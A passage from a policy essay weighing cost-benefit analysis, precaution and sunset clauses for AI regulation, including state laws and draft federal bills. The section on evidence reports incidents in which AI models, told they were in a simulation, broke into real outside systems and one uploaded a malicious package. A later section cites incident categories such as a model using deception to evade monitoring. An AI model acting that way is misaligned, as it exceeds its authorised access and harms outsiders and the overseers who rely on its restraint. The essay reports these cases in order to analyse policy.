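Shulman and Thornley's larger aim is to show that the case does not depend on longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is especially important. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject the sacrifices required by a policy based on the value of all future generations, and that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

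The 0.1-point figure is a judgment. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail the test on their most cautious assumptions. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemize, at most $10 billion pays for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest pays for defenses against pandemics. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and the defenses would be worthwhile against those alone, whereas AI has no comparable record of disasters.

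These results show that cost-benefit analysis does not inherently favor weak rules. A strict rule that lowered the chance of extinction even slightly could pass the test at a very high cost. But these economists all estimated what to spend on safety, and a restriction on developers would also delay the benefits of AI, which counts against it.

### The market-oriented objections

Broughel, in his framework for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, considers it a defect that rules aimed at catastrophic risk can pass the test so easily. Almost any cost can look worth bearing, he writes, in return for a small chance of saving humanity. He compares the argument to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Broughel wants policymakers to set the calculation aside and rely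 instead on his requirement for evidence about the problem and the remedy, to avoid going bankrupt over phantom risks.

The comparison to Pascal's mugging fits some AI rules better than others. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those are opinions, and Shulman and Thornley concede that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. Still, a 5 percent chance of death would be too large to dismiss as a phantom risk. The objection is stronger against claims about how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. A supporter who says only that a reporting form might cut the risk by 1 in 2.4 million is, much like the mugger, asking for money on the basis of a tiny probability without giving evidence for it.

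Broughel prefers two other methods for such risks. In cost-effectiveness analysis, officials agree on a goal, such as avoiding a disaster, and look for the cheapest way to reach it. This avoids putting a price on humanity, but it does not show how much to spend, and officials still have to estimate how much each option would reduce the risk. In risk-risk analysis, they compare the risks a rule reduces with those it increases. This method is more useful for AI, because a pause that binds careful companies might give rogue states or criminal groups an advantage.

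He also contrasts prevention, which relies on rules from above, with resilience, which relies on markets to make society richer and so better able to cope with problems. Resilience does better in four of the eight scenarios he considers and prevention is never clearly better, so he would make resilience the default. That conclusion is hard to accept for extinction, because wealth would not help people recover from it. Broughel acknowledges that society may have only one chance, but counts even this case as uncertain because bans might backfire. That possibility is a reason to examine each ban, but it doesn't support a general presumption for resilience.

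His exception is broader than the rest of his argument suggests. He thinks the most stringent oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he would accept legal restrictions on access to AI software that was likely to give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens.

### Evidence that may arrive too late

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes several strengths of the precautionary principle. The weak form, which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, calls only for "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Kaivanto takes "cost-effective" to mean that benefits exceed costs, so this form is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. Under the strongest form, regulators forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which is a higher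 standard of proof than criminal courts use.

Kaivanto compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. Regulators should block the technology if the first cost is small enough relative to the second, allow it if the first is large enough, and wait and monitor in between. The size of this middle range depends on how well scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If people don't trust the science at all, the middle range disappears and each side acts on its own guess about the costs, as happens in much of the AI debate.

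The precautionary case against Thierer's approach mainly concerns who produces the evidence and when. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect real risks, because AI companies control much of the information regulators would need. They want early rules to focus on producing evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that prove useless if they act on thin evidence, but may leave society exposed if they wait for strong evidence.

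Recent incidents test Thierer's standard, which requires tangible harm or actual market failure rather than conjecture. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

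Unauthorized access by AI agents is therefore no longer conjectural. A rule requiring developers to verify that their test systems are isolated could probably meet Thierer's standard, since the intrusions happened and affected outsiders who had no part in the tests. A model that deliberately hides what it is doing and causes mass death is still conjectural, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A rule aimed at that danger would fail Thierer's standard today and might keep failing it until the harm had occurred.

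Broughel expected early signs to precede an AI disaster, and these incidents may be such signs. But someone who doubts the larger danger can blame a badly configured test, while someone who fears it can point out that the models carried on despite evidence that the targets were real. Outsiders also depend on the company that built the models for much of what they know about the four cases, a dependence that Casper and his colleagues warn about.

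### Waiting and acting early

Both sides also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Opponents of early rules say governments should wait because rules are hard to undo and later ones will rest on better knowledge, while supporters say governments should act because nobody can undo a catastrophe. Weitzman noted the same conflict over climate change, where greenhouse gases and spending on clean technology both build up irreversibly, and some of that spending may turn out to be unnecessary.

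An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to wait for evidence and when it is better to act early. Suppose regulators think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a danger is real, and expect to find out in three years. If it is real, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would halve it. Waiting three years to adopt the rule saves $6 billion. If the catastrophe would kill 1 million people, waiting adds expected deaths valued at only about $210 million, so waiting is better. If it would kill 340 million, that figure rises to about $72 billion. Acting early is then better even if the rule proves needless and stays in force for another 20 years, at a further cost of $40 billion.

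The two kinds of irreversibility are unequal in the extreme case, because legislators can repeal a bad rule, however slowly, but nobody can reverse an extinction. The comparison is closer for smaller harms, because delay can also kill people. Broughel's example is golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. An expiry date would reduce the harm from a needless rule by shortening those 20 years, but Congress has also let safety programs lapse when they reached their expiry dates.

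Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but immediately build the ability to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most advanced systems, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. Agencies would learn to test models before release and share what they found with allied governments. Agencies could also update legal definitions faster than a legislature can, which might have avoided the fixed computing thresholds that Dickinson and Frazier criticize.

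The reason to start now is that such capacity takes years to build. A sunrise clause does not by itself make an agency ready. Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. They also write that, given the stakes, "virtually anything" governments can do to improve the odds even marginally would be worth its cost. Broughel objects to very similar reasoning.

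An office that cost $200 million a year would break even, in the worst case above, by cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 24 million, but nobody could verify so small a cut. A better defense of their proposal is that the office could find out how often serious incidents happen and which safeguards prevent them, information that later cost-benefit analyses will need. The claim of a negligible burden is doubtful for one item on the list, mandatory government testing before release. If testing delayed a major model for months, it could cost the developer and users far more than the office's budget, so that requirement should have its own cost-benefit analysis.

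## How sunset clauses and retrospective reviews work

A cost-benefit analysis made before a rule takes effect is a forecast, and forecasts can be badly wrong, as the dispute over California's cybercrime projections shows. Sunset clauses and retrospective reviews give officials a date by which to compare the forecast with what happened. The main difference is that a rule with a sunset clause expires unless it is renewed by that date, while a rule subject only to review usually stays in force even if officials miss the deadline.

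### The steps and the default

In a complete sunset clause, the legislature sets an end date for a rule, lists the criteria for judging it, and names an evaluator to report before that date. Legislators then vote on renewal, and the rule ends if they vote no or never vote. Many real clauses contain only the end date and the expiry. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* lists further choices for drafters, such as the majority required for renewal and whether a renewed law becomes permanent or gets another end date.

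Frazier thinks unconditional expiry, with no evaluation, suits emergencies such as pandemics, because legislators will grant broad powers more readily if they know the powers will end. If the statute requires an evaluation before the rule expires, legislators can use its findings when they vote on renewal, but the rule still ends if the vote fails. Under a different design, a rule expires only if the agency does not review it on time, so its survival depends on the agency's staff.

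Frazier illustrates sunrise clauses with the California Privacy Protection Agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing privacy rules. He suggests that legislators could have delayed companies' duties until the agency had hired a set number of staff. But a later legislature that disliked the law could then block it by refusing to fund the staff.

| Device | What officials must do | If they do nothing |
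|---|---|---|
| Unconditional expiry | Pass a new law | The rule ends |
| Expiry after evaluation | Evaluate the rule, then vote to renew it | The rule ends |
| Expiry unless reviewed | Complete a review on time | The rule ends |
| Review without expiry | Complete a review, then act on it | The rule stays |
| Sunrise clause | Certify that the conditions hold | The rule never starts |

Repeated renewals add up. If each two-yearly renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing whatever the rule's merits, the rule's chance of surviving five of them is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The interval matters as much as the odds of any single vote:

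| Interval | Renewals needed in ten years | Chance of survival if each renewal has an 80% chance | Chance of survival if each has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 years | 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 3 years | 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 years | 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 10 years | 1 | 80% | 95% |

Reviews without expiry have the opposite fault. Suppose legislators always judge a rule correctly when they vote on it, but find time for only half the votes they should hold. With a sunset clause, every bad rule ends, but so do half the good ones. With review alone, every good rule stays, but so do half the bad ones. The sunset clause does less damage only if:

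b × H > g × V

Here b and g are the shares of rules that are bad and good, H is the yearly harm from keeping a bad rule, and V is the yearly value of a good one. The legislature's slowness cancels out because it multiplies both sides equally. If three rules in four are bad and each costs the public a net $1 billion a year, while the fourth is worth $5 billion a year, review alone is still better. Legislators can reenact a lapsed rule or repeal a bad one later, so either loss lasts only until they act. Even so, the formula explains much of the disagreement over AI. Proponents of sunsets think b is large, while people who worry about catastrophe think V is enormous for a few safeguards.

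### How long the interval should be

Rules go out of date. Frazier describes a federal requirement that truckers set out warning triangles near a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do that, and regulators had not approved a substitute, such as warning lights on the truck.

AI models are changing much faster than trucks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace, time horizons would double five times in Thierer's 18-month interval, a 32-fold increase, and ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold. These figures support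 short intervals better than Thierer's Moore's Law analogy does.

The same pace makes a lapse more serious. If a rule expires and legislators need six months to restore it, time horizons will have roughly tripled by then, and developers may have released several models that the rule would have covered.

Short intervals also leave little to evaluate. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Communications Commission told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that reviews every one or two years came too often for them to see the effects of one change before starting on the next. An AI rule with an 18-month life would be even harder to evaluate, since companies need part of that time to comply and evaluators need part of it to write their report.

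### What past reviews found

In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), GAO reported that nine federal agencies completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules from 2001 through 2006. Most reviews required by a law or order led to no change in the rule. Agencies said the reviews they chose to do led to action more often, largely because they could time them to address problems as they arose.

A review that ends with no change has not necessarily failed. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to reexamine, within ten years, rules with a large effect on many small businesses. The Agriculture Department's marketing service completed 11 of these reviews, and none led to a change. In nine cases, the service explained that it had already modified the rules many times as the industry changed. But some reviews were not thorough. In one, the agency relied only on public comments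 and ignored the other four factors the law required it to consider.

A later GAO report, also titled *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), gives much more favorable results. It covered 22 executive agencies that had planned more than 650 analyses under orders from the Obama administration. By August 2013 they had completed 246 and taken final action on them, and more than 90 percent of those led an agency to revise, clarify or eliminate regulatory text. Frazier infers that if careful rules need reform so often, legislators probably get statutes wrong too. The figure can't support that inference, because the agencies chose which rules to analyze, presumably starting with those they already thought needed work, and because clarifying a sentence counts as a change.

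The agencies estimated savings in only 38 of the 246 cases, about 15 percent. These estimates were mostly new forecasts, so they are little help in judging whether the original cost-benefit analyses were right. Some of the forecast savings were large. The Labor Department, with no expiry date forcing it to act, brought chemical hazard labels into line with the international standard, a change that Frazier says was expected to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years.

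Agencies in both GAO reports said that shortages of staff time and data hindered their reviews. American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022) found that agencies often fail to publish all the assumptions and methods behind their original analyses, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the forecasts against the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* concluded that agencies were unlikely to do many more Section 610 reviews without tracking, oversight and meaningful enforcement.

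The Department of Health and Human Services issued a severe rule to enforce reviews in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. Most of the department's regulations would expire unless staff assessed them on time and fully reviewed those with a large effect on small businesses. Staff usually had ten years from a regulation's adoption, and about five years to catch up on older ones. The department had roughly 18,000 regulations, but staff could have assessed many of them in groups that came from the same rulemaking.

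A California county and several health groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, before it had taken effect, so there are no results to study. An obvious weakness in its design was that a late review would have penalized the public. For example, a food-safety standard could have expired because the staff responsible for it were busy with an outbreak.

States have longer experience, but mostly with sunsets for agencies and licensing boards rather than individual rules. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within several years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its system, in which a standing commission with professional staff evaluates each agency before the legislature votes. By the commission's own count, the process has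 abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more. This suggests a well-funded evaluator can make expiry dates work, but it is weak evidence about their effect on regulation, because Texas might have closed some of those agencies anyway.

### Two state AI laws

Utah's 2024 AI law took effect on May 1, 2024, and was written to expire on May 1, 2025. It required businesses to tell consumers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose its use without being asked.

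In 2025 legislators moved the end date to July 1, 2027, and narrowed the disclosure duties in a separate bill. Licensed professionals now have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive personal data or medical, legal or financial advice. Other businesses have to disclose it only when clearly asked. Companies whose AI identifies itself throughout a conversation are protected from penalties.

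This is close to what proponents hope for, since legislators returned to a recent law, kept it and narrowed it. The expiry date probably helped bring them back, although they could have passed the bill without one. But a year was too short to show whether disclosure had protected anyone, so the changes must have rested mainly on judgment and complaints about the burden.

In 2019 California barred police from using face recognition with body cameras, starting in January 2020. Supporters had first sought a permanent ban but settled for three years. An attempt to extend the ban failed in 2022, and it ended on January 1, 2023. The statute didn't require anyone to study whether the technology had become more accurate or how much the ban had hindered the police. Legislators could let the ban end by blocking an extension, without proving that the danger had passed.

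### Time limits on restraints

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* in June 2026. It would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but the preemption would end three years after enactment unless Congress reauthorized it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws would continue to apply.

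The sections of the draft that require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits would also end after three years, as would the Commerce Department's authority to write regulations for the transparency section. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would end the authorities of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license the auditors, after the same period. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no sunset for the developers' duties, and news coverage concentrated on the time limit for preemption.

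Whistleblower protection has no end date, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law, and much less of that law would remain once the developers' duties expired.

If everything lapsed together, states could regulate model development again, so developers would not be left free of rules. This makes the result of congressional inaction more balanced than under an ordinary sunset clause, and it gives both sides a reason to negotiate. But each section has its own sunset, so Congress could let the federal duties expire while renewing the preemption that stops states from regulating development. A single clause that made the preemption depend on the duties would prevent this.

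The draft provides for evidence that Congress could use in deciding whether to renew it. Large developers would need their first audit within a year and another every six months, which allows about four rounds before expiry. The center's director would report to Congress each year from January 2028 on incidents, audits and gaps in the director's powers. If Congress passed the draft early in 2027, it would have two of these reports well before the deadline. Dickinson and Frazier recommend specifying what findings would justify renewal, which the draft doesn't do.

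The sponsors never introduced the full draft. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as drawn from the larger proposal. Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to two House committees. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

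The 2004 limit on spaceflight safety rules, which Thierer cites as a precedent, was supposed to end in December 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, then by a few months at a time, and in 2024 to January 1, 2028. A limit meant to last eight years will have lasted 23. The 2015 extension came about a year after a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart and killed the co-pilot. Supporters reasonably argued that the industry still had too few flights for regulators to learn from. But the end date didn't depend on any test, such as a number of flights, so the industry could make the same argument each time.

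### When a safety program lapses

After a series of temporary authorizations, Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire in 2023. The program, which began in 2007, addressed a rare but severe danger by requiring about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. Federal staff inspected the sites and checked workers' names against a terrorism watch list.

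In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. The Senate tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should first check whether such programs duplicated others. The authority lapsed on July 28. Inspections and name checks stopped, and companies' security measures became voluntary. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

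The program expired despite overwhelming support in the House and the backing of the main chemical industry group. Industry support helped to renew the spaceflight limit, but it was not enough here. The expiry did not result from a finding that the program had failed, and the agency that ran it said that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. Paul's question about duplication deserved an answer, but a review without an expiry date could have answered it while the inspections continued.

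The lapse will also be hard to evaluate. Terrorist attacks on chemical sites may always have been unlikely, so a few years without one would not show whether the program was necessary.

The same difficulty would affect reviews of AI safeguards. If a rule cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no catastrophe over a two-year review period would be about 99.9 percent with the rule and 99.8 percent without it. The evaluator would almost certainly find compliance costs and no disaster, whether or not the rule worked. Under Thierer's tangible-harm standard, the safeguard could then expire because no harm had occurred, even if it had reduced the risk.

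### Measuring what a safeguard does

Evaluators can solve part of this problem by counting smaller, more frequent events. The FRONTIER Act defines several, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring. Suppose developers have 40 serious incidents a year and a testing rule cuts this to 20. Over two years, an evaluator would count about 40 incidents instead of the expected 80, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

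Such counts can also mislead. A new duty to report incidents will raise the recorded number even if the true number falls, so reporting should begin before the safeguard takes effect. Fewer small incidents may not mean a lower risk of a very large one if the two have different causes. If the reporting duty expires along with the safeguard, as it would under the Great American AI Act draft, nobody will have the figures to show whether the lapse did harm.

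Audit findings can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident. Under the draft FRONTIER Act, auditors would judge whether each large developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This applies a cost-benefit test to the model rather than to the rule, and auditors would face the same shortage of evidence about probabilities. They could at least check whether a developer had isolated its test systems or fixed a flaw it knew about.

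Someone would still have to use those findings to judge the law itself. In 2007, people outside government told GAO that agencies should review two to five important rules a year in depth instead of many rules superficially. They and officials also recommended independent reviews, among other practices. Frazier suggests that the AI centers at university law schools could do the evaluations. They would be cheaper than a new agency and have less stake in the result. But the draft Great American AI Act exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a law school could not obtain them unless Congress gave it special access. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, so a small funded office with clearance to read the reports would probably work better.

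Another option is to keep the duties permanent and make only the technical details temporary. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and regulators would have to review that threshold, and those for developers' revenue and spending, at least every two years. They would review their requirements for safety frameworks every year. Companies would keep their duties even if Congress missed a deadline, and regulators would focus most on the numbers most likely to go out of date.

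However, the bill lets regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would address Dickinson and Frazier's complaint that fixed thresholds cover more and more models over time. But regulators would need to lower them if better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. A threshold that actually expired would need a fallback, such as keeping the old number until regulators set a new one, because otherwise nobody could tell which companies the law covered.
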